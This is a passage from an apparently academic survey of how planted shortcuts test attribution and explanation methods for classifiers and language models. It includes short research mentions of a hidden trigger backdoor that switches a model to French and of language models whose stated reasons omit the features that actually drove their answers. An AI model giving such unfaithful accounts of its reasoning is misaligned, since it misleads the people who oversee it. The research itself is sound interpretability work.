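BERT is small by current standards. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted cues in a classifier built on Gemma 3, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters that can process both text and images. Each input combined a picture of a digit with a short text record. In 2% of the inputs, a line beginning "Site:" revealed the label. The researchers tested the classifier on inputs where this line contradicted the other evidence. The classifier followed the line in 77% of these cases, and the researchers used only those to evaluate the explanations.

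The method generates edits to the picture and the text that change the prediction, then calculates how much of the change in score comes from the picture, the text, and the interaction between them. It flags an input for review if the result is unusual compared with a set of reference inputs. With a threshold of 0.10, which selects inputs that rank among the most unusual tenth, it flagged 73.8% of the cases with the text shortcut and none of those without a shortcut. A stricter threshold of 0.05 lowered the detection rate to 61.9%, while a looser one of 0.20 raised it to 81.0%, with false alarms on 4.4% of the digit inputs.

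Hasić and colleagues started with a very small sample of 15 inputs for each type of shortcut and explained each input three times. A rate of 73.8% corresponds to 31 of 42 explanations, which would fit 14 inputs. With so few inputs, the true rate could be from roughly 45% to 90%. The method also depends on the shortcut being rare. The researchers acknowledge that if half of the inputs contained a "Site:" line, heavy reliance on that text would look normal.

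A flag means only that the text had an unusual influence, so Hasić and colleagues also measured whether each method located the planted line. They scored each method by dividing the overlap between the highlighted text and the planted line by the total text covered by either. Gradient times input scored 0.24 and a version of SHAP scored 0.62. Their own edits scored 1.00, as did EAGLE, which searches for evidence that is both sufficient and necessary for the prediction. This is consistent with the argument for using edits to check a heatmap, although one planted line in an artificial record is easy to find.

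Other recent work plants cues in language models for different purposes. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) uses actors' names in film reviews to trace a shortcut through a model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a hidden trigger that makes a language model switch to French. The paper calculates gradient scores for internal features (patterns of activity within the network) instead of for words. In the late layers, a feature can score highly because it helps produce the French text, even though changing it does not control the response to the trigger. A developer who relied on the score alone would blame the wrong part of the network.

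Some work on larger models tests explanations without a known answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) evaluates its method on versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters by deleting the highest-scoring sentences. The method beat the simpler alternative in every comparison reported for two question-answering data sets and one of mathematics problems. But deletion scores have the weaknesses already described, and they cannot show whether the method would find a cue the model is known to use. The gradient norm's good results on BERT did not hold for the LSTM, so they may not hold for these larger models either.

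### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

Planted shortcuts differ from natural ones, mostly in ways that make them easier to find. "Zeroa" appears in no ordinary text, so the model learns its meaning entirely from the planted examples, whereas "hate" and "wanted" have many uses, and a classifier may treat them differently in each. Bastings and colleagues note that researchers could plant existing words instead, as long as no text in the data contradicts the planted rule. To make "not" a sign of a negative review, for example, researchers would have to remove every positive review that contains it.

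Planted rules also usually hold in every example, while natural cues are only partly reliable. In the invented training data from the previous section, 75% of the reviews with "I wanted to" were negative. A model might give such a phrase a little weight in one review and a lot in another, so there is no single correct score for the phrase.

The image experiments of Zhou and colleagues show how the known answer becomes a range. Suppose a model is always right with the planted cue, guesses when it has no information, and has an accuracy of at most r from the original content alone. Averaged over the two possible orders, the cue's Shapley value for accuracy is

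½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = ½ × (1.5 − r)

This is a minimum, because the model may use the original content less than it could. The cue and the original content together add 0.5, so the cue's share is at least 1.5 − r. That share must be 100% when r = 0.5, but can be anywhere from 70% to 100% when r = 0.8. As the original content became more informative, SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as expected, but its scores for the other planted cues did not.

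Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested heatmaps on a natural cue, the numerical ratings in IMDB reviews. They took 100 reviews that contained a rating and replaced the rating with 10 minus its value, for example changing 8 to 2. This reversed BERT's prediction in 34% of the reviews, and deleting the rating did so in 9%. With gradients, a number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64% of the reviews, compared with 78% for integrated gradients and 1.7% for random scores. These results are encouraging, but it is unknown how often the rating belonged in the top five, because the rest of the text may have determined the prediction in some reviews.

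Many natural shortcuts are not tied to particular words. A model that relies on word overlap in HANS, for example, is using a relation between the two sentences. Even a perfect heatmap could only colour the shared words, which might be all the words in the pair. Pezeshkpour and colleagues instead highlighted words in the training examples that most resembled the test pair. Unlike the HANS pairs, these examples also contained words that their two sentences did not share. With one combination of methods, the top highlighted word appeared in both sentences in 71.6% of cases, compared with 16.7% for a random choice, which made the pattern easier to recognise. Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating the protocol for shortcuts based on overlap or syntax rather than relying on results for single words.

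A person also has to notice the cue in the explanation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted adjectives, first names or pronouns in film reviews and asked nine graduate students with relevant experience to identify these cues from explanations of the model's errors. The students identified 31.6% of the planted cues with integrated gradients and 47.0% with highlighted training examples. In a 2022 image study, Adebayo and others raised the related problem that explanations may not help people who don't know which cue to look for.

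### What a developer can conclude from a successful test

Zhou and colleagues recommend a trial run before anyone interprets heatmaps of a real model. The developer trains a copy of the classifier on data with a planted cue, confirms that the copy relies on it, and computes heatmaps with the same settings planned for the real model. The planted cue should resemble the suspected one as closely as possible. To test whether a method could reveal reliance on "I wanted to", the developer might plant another three-word opening made of ordinary words and have it agree with the label in 75% of cases rather than all. The model may then use the phrase in only some reviews, so the developer also needs to replace it in each test review and record how much the score changes.

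Suppose the method highlights the planted phrase in 90 of 100 reviews where the copy relies on it, and in 10 of 100 where a control model does not. Before looking at the real classifier's heatmap, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that it relied on "I wanted to" in the example review. If the method performs equally well on the real model, the heatmap would change this estimate as follows:

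- If the heatmap highlights the phrase, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.90/0.10 = 2.25, a probability of 69%.
- If it does not, the odds fall to 0.25 × 0.10/0.90 = 0.028, a probability of about 3%.

The natural phrase may be harder to detect than the planted one. If the method highlights it in only 50 of 100 cases where the classifier relies on it, and raises as many false alarms as before, the probability that the classifier relies on the phrase is 56% when it is highlighted and 12% when it is pale. A pale phrase is then much weaker evidence that the classifier ignored it, so it is still worth replacing "wanted" in the review, even though the method did well in the dry run.

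## What people and other models conclude from an explanation

The planted-cue tests count a cue as found when its tokens have the highest scores. A developer reading the heatmap still has to notice those tokens and draw the right conclusion, and can fail even if every score is faithful.

Suppose the heatmap of the example review correctly shows that the model relies on "I wanted to" as well as "hate". The developer may overlook "I wanted to" because the words express no opinion, or see the colour on them and decide the heatmap is broken. A developer who believes the heatmap may still wrongly expect the model to label every review containing the phrase as negative. Researchers have therefore tested whether people notice shortcuts in explanations, how accurately they read the colours, and whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers.

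### Known and unknown cues in images

The pictures of dogs and birds on matching backgrounds come from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained image classifiers with known faults and checked whether heatmaps revealed them. Some methods highlighted the backgrounds, but the researchers knew to look there. Other faults, such as altered weights, make a model's predictions wrong, and Idahl and colleagues point out that a developer could find those by monitoring accuracy.

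Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what the spurious cue is. All their experiments used images (X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs). They planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class. The cue was either a visible hospital tag, a visible pattern of stripes, or a slight blurring of the background.

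They confirmed that a model relied on a cue by editing images, much as a developer would edit a review. They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had not assigned to the class linked with it. The "spurious score" is the share of these images that the model then assigns to that class. If adding the tag to 100 hand X-rays moved 90 of them to "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.90. They counted a model as relying on a shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

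Three measures then compare pairs of heatmaps:

| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | The shortcut model's heatmap of an image with the cue, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the cue | The method shows the cue |
| Unknown cue | The shortcut model's and a normal model's heatmaps of an image without the cue | Someone who has no image with the cue would see nothing unusual |
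| False alarm | The shortcut model's and a normal model's heatmaps of an image with the cue | The heatmap looks similar whether or not the model relies on the cue |

The comparison uses a standard index of visual similarity. Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The next table gives results for the hand X-rays, and its middle columns combine plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image.

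| Measure | Tag, three gradient methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three gradient methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unknown cue | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

Someone who knew what to look for could find the tag in the heatmaps, but not the blur. The heatmaps also highlighted the tag for normal models, which ignored it. On tagged images, these models' heatmaps scored 0.46 to 0.61 for similarity to the ideal heatmap of a model that relies on the tag. Guided backpropagation had the best result for known cues and the worst for false alarms, as expected, since its output on ordinary images hardly depends on what the network has learned.

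The results for unknown cues are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert a developer who had only images without the cue. But by their own rule, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the shortcut model's heatmaps looked only weakly similar to the normal model's. This difference may not be useful, because two normal models from different training runs might differ just as much, and a developer with only one model has no normal version to compare it with.

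Other kinds of explanation also depended on guessing the shortcut correctly. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept, which the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied examples of them, but its scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal the shortcut. Influence functions retrieved training images with the tag if the test image also had one. To find the shortcut in a text model, a developer would likewise have to choose a review containing "I wanted to" and ask for an explanation of the label "negative".

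### Ratings from 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for deployment. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible misleading cues and did not warn the other. These are the median ratings:

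| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the shortcut model, since every median was 3 or higher. With a warning, only the group that used TCAV did. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations were effective when people didn't know about the cue.

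The medians are slightly more favourable to explanations than that. Even without a warning, people with heatmaps or TCAV rated the shortcut model one point below the normal one, while people with no explanation gave both a 4. The warning did not widen this gap. TCAV users who were warned rated both models one point lower, so the warning may have made them more suspicious in general rather than better at telling the models apart. But medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and a small shift in the underlying ratings can produce a one-point gap. A rating of 3 would also be a weak reason to stop a deployment.

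### A trained classifier in place of the reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the three similarity measures are hard to interpret. In a test with artificial explanations, a heatmap of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, almost as high as the 1.000 for a perfect heatmap.

They propose replacing the human reader with a classifier that predicts from one explanation whether the model behind it relies on a shortcut. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations of the remaining 30 of each. The classifier's test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 is chance. The images were drawings of simple shapes from two collections, and the cues were a small square, a stripe,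 and noise over the whole picture. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the three cues.

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

Every type of explanation contained some information about the shortcut. In 3dshapes, the heatmaps revealed the shortcut with an accuracy of at least 0.98, even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that a person could have used to detect it.

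This answers only part of the criticism. The cue was absent from some of the test images, but the classifier had learned from labelled explanations of 140 models, half of which relied on that cue. A developer with one suspicious text classifier has no such collection. To build one, the developer would have to plant a suspected cue in many copies of the model, and so would already need to have guessed the cue that the explanation was supposed to reveal. The classifier trained on explanations may also have detected some side effect of training on altered images, which would show that something was wrong but not which cue to remove.

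### How people read coloured words

A text heatmap colours words that already mean something to the reader. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this changes how important a word seems. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 short English reviews each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each review had been to the model, collecting 7,500 ratings in total. The colours were random, so any consistent difference in ratings between words with the same colour had to come from the reader or the display, not from an attribution method.

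Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings, as it should, but ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger coloured area behind a longer word. On the scale used by their statistical model, colour accounts for a range of ten units or more and word length for about one, so the distortion from word length is relatively small. The distortion matters most when two words have similar colours.

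Participants also rated words with strongly positive or negative meanings higher than their colour justified. Schuff and colleagues think that people were partly judging which words they would have used themselves. One participant gave a red full stop a rating of only 3 because they could not see why it would be important. If a model did rely on full stops, this participant would have discounted a faithful heatmap.

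Factors unrelated to a word also affected how important people rated it. Ratings rose over the session and were lower in longer sentences. People judged colours relative to the rest of the sentence, so a word with an unchanged score could seem less important next to darker words.

In a second experiment, 25 German speakers gave 3,750 ratings for a fact-checking task. Word length again affected the ratings, though the effect levelled off after about 15 characters. A word's position in the sentence also affected them, although it had made no detectable difference in English, and capitals raised them. A third experiment used real integrated gradients for English reviews instead of random colours, and collected 9,000 ratings from 60 people. Of these distortions, only word length appeared in all three experiments, while the effect of sentiment appeared only in the first.

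In the example review, a heatmap might give "I", "wanted", "to" and "hate" the same colour. These results suggest that many readers would still pick "hate", because it has the strongest sentiment and because "I" and "to" are short. Schuff and colleagues measured how important single words seemed to people, but did not test whether people then blamed the wrong cue for an error.

The 60 people in the third experiment also saw two alternative displays. Bar charts, which give every word a column of the same width, removed the effect of word length. The other display adjusted the colours to cancel the distortions found in the first experiment. It removed the drift over the session but introduced a different distortion for word length. Neither display stopped people from judging a word relative to the others in its sentence.

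### The influence of neighbouring words

A follow-up study, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), examined phrases. In it, 100 people rated words in 150 Wikipedia sentences. Of these people, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP scores. The effect of word length appeared again in both groups.

With random scores, a word's importance rating moved towards the importance of the word on its left if the two formed a common phrase. For example, "York" in "New York" would seem more important if "New" had a darker colour. If the two words did not belong to the same phrase, the rating moved the other way, so a dark word on the left made the next word seem less important.

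The evidence that neighbouring words matter is stronger than the evidence about how they matter. The effect of unrelated left neighbours was clear (p = 0.002), but the effects of left neighbours within a phrase (p = 0.038) and unrelated right neighbours (p = 0.049) were only just significant. With SHAP scores, the effect within a phrase came from the right neighbour, and only for words with low scores. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that this is because the SHAP scores of adjacent words depend on each other.

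Coloured explanations are especially hard to read for familiar constructions, because an attribution method spreads their importance over several words. Readers may misjudge the colours of "I", "wanted" and "to" and also add them up incorrectly. A single score for the whole phrase, shown as a bar, would avoid both problems, provided the developer already suspects the phrase.

### Judging explanations by the faults they reveal

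Idahl and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help developers find faults in a model. Some earlier researchers tested this by asking people to identify the wrong reason behind a model's predictions, or to choose the better of two models when only one had a fault. Others let people correct the model and measured the improvement. Idahl and colleagues want researchers to share a collection of faulty text classifiers, so that results for different explanation methods are comparable.

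They describe a planted cue with two numbers:

productivity = texts with the cue and its most common label / all texts with the cue

coverage = texts with the cue / all texts

In the invented training data, "I wanted to" has a productivity of 75% (120 of 160 reviews) and a coverage of 1.6% (160 of 10,000). A cue needs enough of both for the model to learn it. It should also look natural, because people can spot an odd cue without any explanation. One earlier data set had the word "text" inserted at random places in positive film reviews and "video" in negative ones, which produced ungrammatical sentences such as "the performances take text the movie to a higher level".

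Coverage also determines how long it takes to find the fault. The cue that Idahl and colleagues created, the word "movie", appeared in fewer than 3.3% of the sentences, and the problem was not visible in heatmaps of the others. A developer would need to read heatmaps of about 90 randomly chosen sentences for a 95% chance of seeing the word at least once. For "I wanted to", which has a coverage of 1.6%, the number is 186. In experiments that show people only texts containing the cue, participants don't have to do this search, so explanations look more useful than they would be in practice.

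Starting from the model's errors shortens the search, but it misses texts that the model labels correctly for the wrong reason. For example, a model that relies on the opening phrase correctly labels "I wanted to love this film" as negative, so a reader who starts from errors has no reason to look at the heatmap for that text.

Idahl and colleagues did not run a user study, but an experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues is close to what they have in mind. In that experiment, graduate students found fewer than half of the planted cues. However, the students worked from the model's errors, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly they would find such cues in a large collection of mostly correct predictions.

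### Predicting the model from its explanation

Another test is simulatability. An explanation passes if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs.

Suppose an observer knows that the model labelled the example review "negative" and sees a heatmap that highlights only "hate". The observer would expect the label to stay the same when "expected" replaces "wanted", and might expect it to change when "resist" replaces "hate". In the invented results, the first edit changed the label and the second did not. An explanation that named "I wanted to" would have led the observer to predict both results correctly.

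Simulatability measures how well an observer predicts the model's actual answers, so it does not depend on whether the observer finds the explanation convincing. It resembles the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues, except that an observer makes the prediction instead of a formula. It can also expose a heatmap that is correct but not informative enough, such as the one that models A and C shared for "not good".

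Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the idea to language models' explanations of their own answers. They tested 18 models from 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They turned records from seven data sets into short descriptions, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee was likely to leave. The models were thus acting as text classifiers, though the texts were much more regular than film reviews.

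Each test had four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar record from the same data set, usually one that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure.
3. Another language model predicts the first model's answer for this record, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the first model's actual answer.

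Because the second record is a real one, this procedure avoids the strange texts that deletion can produce. Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of records and five predictor models, and they summarised the results as the normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, removing about 35% of their errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse. The table shows five of the 18 models, with all figures in percent.

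| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

All 18 models had a positive gain, between 11.0% and 36.5%. They could not achieve a perfect score because they sometimes change their answer when asked the same question again. Mayne and colleagues estimate that this inconsistency limits the gain to 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B. Its actual gain was 35.6%, so most of its shortfall from a perfect score has another cause.

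The gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. On those dilemmas, a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had a gain of −30.4%, so an observer would have done better to ignore its explanations.

### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

An explanation could help an observer predict a model's answers without containing anything specific to that model. If it only lists sensible reasons for a diagnosis, and most models use similar reasons, it will help the observer predict any of them. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

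| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision process that an outside observer lacks. But the borrowed explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, although the models that wrote them could not have observed how the first model reached its answer. Most of the gain is therefore compatible with explanations that are plausible and happen to fit many models.

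Part of the improvement also comes from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, they often expected the answer to change when it did not. The rate of this error ranged from 17% to 39% across predictors, and fell to between 12% and 20% with an explanation. The two strongest predictors improved by only about 5 percentage points overall, compared with 11 to 12 for the other three.

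### False alarms and misses in verbal explanations

A verbal explanation, like a heatmap, can name a feature that doesn't affect the answer (a false alarm) or omit one that does (a miss).

In one of the moral dilemmas tested by Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. This change was probably not random, which would mean that the victims' sex affected the answer but was missing from the explanation, and that the principle did not determine the answer as claimed.

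Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the answer wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. Some of these predictions might have been wrong even without the explanation, and some may reflect a random change in the model's answer. In an income-prediction task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 to 1.6 times as common when the two records differed in education, but no more common when they differed in sex, race or age, so the problem was not mainly hidden social bias.

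Neither the gain nor the rate of misleading explanations distinguishes a false alarm from a miss. Changing one feature at a time, as in the edits to the example review, would separate the two. Mayne and colleagues allowed two features to change because single changes cannot show how features work together, but this makes it harder to trace a wrong prediction to one part of the explanation.

### Why other studies found verbal explanations unfaithful

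Earlier studies used a different test and reached less favourable conclusions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), which Mayne and colleagues cite, Turpin and colleagues added hidden cues that biased a model's answers and checked whether its explanations mentioned them. This is similar to planting a shortcut, but the cue is in the prompt instead of the training data.

The two tests can give different but correct results for the same explanations. Suppose a language model relies on ordinary sentiment words and on "I wanted to", but its explanations mention only the sentiment words. In 100 pairs of related reviews, a predictor is right 70 times without the explanations and 82 times with them, so the explanations reduce its errors by 40%. Only five of the pairs differ in the phrase, so mistakes on those pairs hardly affect the average. A hidden-cue test would reveal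 the shortcut because it would use only reviews in which "I wanted to" changed the label, and none of the explanations for those reviews would mention the phrase.

Mayne and colleagues object to hidden-cue tests because newer models fall for the cues less often, which leaves fewer cases to test. An explanation is right to omit a cue that had no effect, so such cases can't count against it. Their own measure avoids this problem because the features of a patient or an employee still affect better models' answers. However, explanations can score well on it by getting the common features right, even if they omit a rare shortcut.

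These seven data sets gave models no obvious incentive to misreport their reasoning, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether explanations would be as informative if they had one.

A developer can apply either test to a single error. Suppose a language model labels the example review "negative" and explains that "could not" shows the reviewer's disappointment. If that explanation is correct, removing "and could not" should clearly change the score. If the score barely moves, but falls sharply when "expected" replaces "wanted", the explanation cites words that had little effect and omits one that mattered.

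## Tracing a shortcut inside the network

Replacing "wanted" with "expected" can show that a classifier relies on a phrase, but not how the phrase affects the label. A developer with the model's weights can investigate how it does so by changing activations, the numbers the network computes between the text and the label.

### Path patching

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and update it layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP, which processes each position separately and often adds information associated with a word or name. These components all add their outputs to the residual stream. In a decoder model such as GPT-2, each position receives information only from earlier ones, and the model gives its answer at the last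 position.

Because the outputs add up, a researcher can estimate how far each component moves the answer towards one of two labels:

LD(z) = z · (u_A − u_B)

Here z is the component's output, and u_A and u_B are the lists of numbers the model uses to convert the final residual stream into scores for labels A and B. LD stands for logit difference. A logit is a score before the model turns it into a probability.

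Path patching tests whether a component carries the effect of a suspect cue, such as a name. It takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the text with the suspect name and record the logit difference at the end.
2. Run the same text with a neutral name of the same length in tokens, and save the activations.
3. Run the first text again, replace one component's activations with the saved ones, and measure the change in the logit difference.

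If replacing one head's output removes much of the name's effect, that head is part of the route. The researcher can also choose which later components receive the replaced activations, sending them only to the model's output to measure the head's direct effect, or only to a later head to measure the effect that passes through that later head.

### Actors' names in GPT-2

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens used path patching to trace a shortcut they had planted using real names. They shortened IMDB reviews to two sentences and trained GPT-2 to label them as positive or negative. In about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, they inserted either a "good" actor, who appeared only in positive reviews, or a "bad" one, who appeared only in negative reviews. (The paper once gives this figure as 0.03%, but the 72 reviews it mentions match 0.3%.) They trained four models,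 each with a different pair of arbitrarily chosen actors. The table gives the models' average accuracy in percent on about 10,000 test reviews, each in three versions.

| Test reviews | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.78 | 84.09 | 54.30 |
| Negative | 33.43 | 69.91 | 87.41 |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average, but the effect varied greatly between the four models. On negative reviews, the good actor's name lowered accuracy by 24 points in one model and by 51 in another. When only 0.1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, two models still learned a clear shortcut, with the good actor's name lowering their accuracy by about 15 points each. The other two learned almost none, and their accuracy fell by less than one point.

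Eshuijs and colleagues then traced the bad actor's effect on 200 positive reviews in one model. The direct effect came mainly from three heads in the last two layers, and no MLP layer had a significant direct effect. When they patched activations through those heads, the MLP layers did have an effect, especially the first layer. They conclude that the MLP layers add associations at the name's position, and that the late heads copy these to the last position, where they shift the label.

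To test this account, they took reviews containing a random name and replaced the activations along this route with those from runs where the text named the bad actor. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the text itself named the bad actor. By their calculation, the route reproduced 57% of the effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative reviews, where the bad actor's name raises accuracy. The remaining 43% and 31% therefore travelled by other routes.

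The bad actor's name shifts the model's score but doesn't always determine the label, although the paper describes the model as deciding on a label before it has processed the whole review. The name's position in GPT-2 contains no information about later words, but the last position combines the name's contribution with everything else. This model still correctly labelled 63.5% of the positive reviews that contained the name.

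### Switching off the heads

If a few heads carry the shortcut, switching them off should remove it. Eshuijs and colleagues tried this on one model, with these accuracies in percent:

| Test reviews | Original actor, before | Original actor, after | Misleading actor, before | Misleading actor, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 82.5 | 82.2 | 62.9 | 81.4 |
| Negative | 72.5 | 73.1 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

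A misleading name now lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points, down from 30, while accuracy with the original names hardly changed. That second result matters because switching off important heads at random could also weaken a shortcut, but lower ordinary accuracy as well.

Almost all of the remaining drop came from the good actor's name, which still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11.3 points, while the bad actor's name lowered it by only 0.8 points on positive ones. The two names may affect the model through different heads. In another of the models, none of the three most important heads for the bad actor were among the three most important for the good actor. Later heads can also compensate for heads that a researcher has switched off.

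Natural shortcuts may be harder to remove this way. As the planted names became rarer in the training data, their effect spread over more components. At the lowest frequencies, the most important head no longer treated the planted name differently from a random one.

### Head-based Token Attribution

Eshuijs and colleagues turned their findings into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects the heads whose output has a large logit difference at the last position, and then divides that effect among the tokens from which the heads copied information:

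HTA(token i) = Σ Aᵢ × LD(xᵢW)

The sum runs over the selected heads. Aᵢ is the share of a head's attention that goes from the last position to token i, xᵢ is the residual stream at token i just before the head's layer, and W is the matrix that determines what the head copies from there. If a head gives an actor's surname 50% of its attention, and the information there has a logit difference of 3, the surname's score is 1.5. If "dull" has a logit difference of 4 but receives only 2% of the attention, its score is 0.08.

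HTA needs one run of the model and no gradients, while LIME needs at least 1,000 runs. To compare the methods, the researchers scored 1,000 positive reviews with the bad actor's planted name and again with a random name. A good method should score the planted name higher, so this tests for false alarms as well as misses. They used AUROC, here the probability that a planted name scores higher than a random one, and Cohen's d, the distance between the two average scores divided by their typical spread. HTA and LIME were similar on AUROC, and both beat integrated gradients. HTA did better on Cohen's d, so a developer could choose a cutoff with less risk of error.

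The comparison somewhat favours HTA, because the researchers designed it after seeing how this kind of shortcut works in this model. Integrated gradients might do better with another baseline, as it did in the token-planting tests of Bastings and colleagues. Across the reviews without planted names, the five highest-scoring words in each review included a total of 29 sentiment words for HTA, 29 for LIME and 16 for integrated gradients, but this count measures plausibility, not faithfulness to the model.

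HTA can be misleading for whole phrases because it identifies the position from which a head copied information, which may differ from the word that supplied it. A model that processes a sentence correctly may collect the result at the full stop, and HTA would then highlight the full stop. For the rating "4/10", HTA gave "10" a higher score than "4" because the rating is complete only at "10".

In "I wanted to hate this film and could not", the position of "hate" can already contain information about "I wanted to" when the late heads copy from it. HTA might therefore highlight only "hate" even if the model relies on the whole phrase "I wanted to hate". A developer could check this by replacing "wanted" and recomputing the scores. If the score on "hate" falls sharply, that score included the effect of the earlier words.

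### Shortcuts without a responsible head

Only a few heads carried the actor shortcut, but other shortcuts are more spread out. In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that classifies a text by choosing among options. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a description that defines it. They moved every name to another option's description. On a sample of 320 questions, a version of Laya they had trained further chose the option with the familiar name 66.9% of the time, although its description was now wrong.

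Laya computes each option's score at a marker token placed in front of it. When the researchers blocked attention from the markers to the names in 4 of the 28 layers, the rate fell to 16.2%. Accuracy with the original names barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%. Blocking attention from the markers to the question, the text or the other options had little effect, which is good evidence that the rate fell because the markers lost access to the names rather than because blocking attention disrupted the model in general.

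But switching off a single head never reduced the shortcut by more than 8.8 points. Switching off the 80 most influential of the 448 heads weakened it considerably, but also cut accuracy with the original names to 41.9%. The remedy that worked for the actors' names would therefore have made this model too inaccurate to use. Across all heads, the share of attention on the names was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with the effect of switching the head off, so attention was a poor guide to which heads mattered.

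Khan and colleagues also trained a version on texts with shuffled or meaningless option names, which reduced the shortcut to 11.2%. When they blocked attention to the descriptions in the same four layers, the shortcut rose to 55.9%. They conclude that the model still reads the names but that the descriptions outweigh them. But with the descriptions blocked, the names are almost the only information left about each option. The rise shows that the model can still use names, but it is weaker evidence of how much they affect ordinary predictions.

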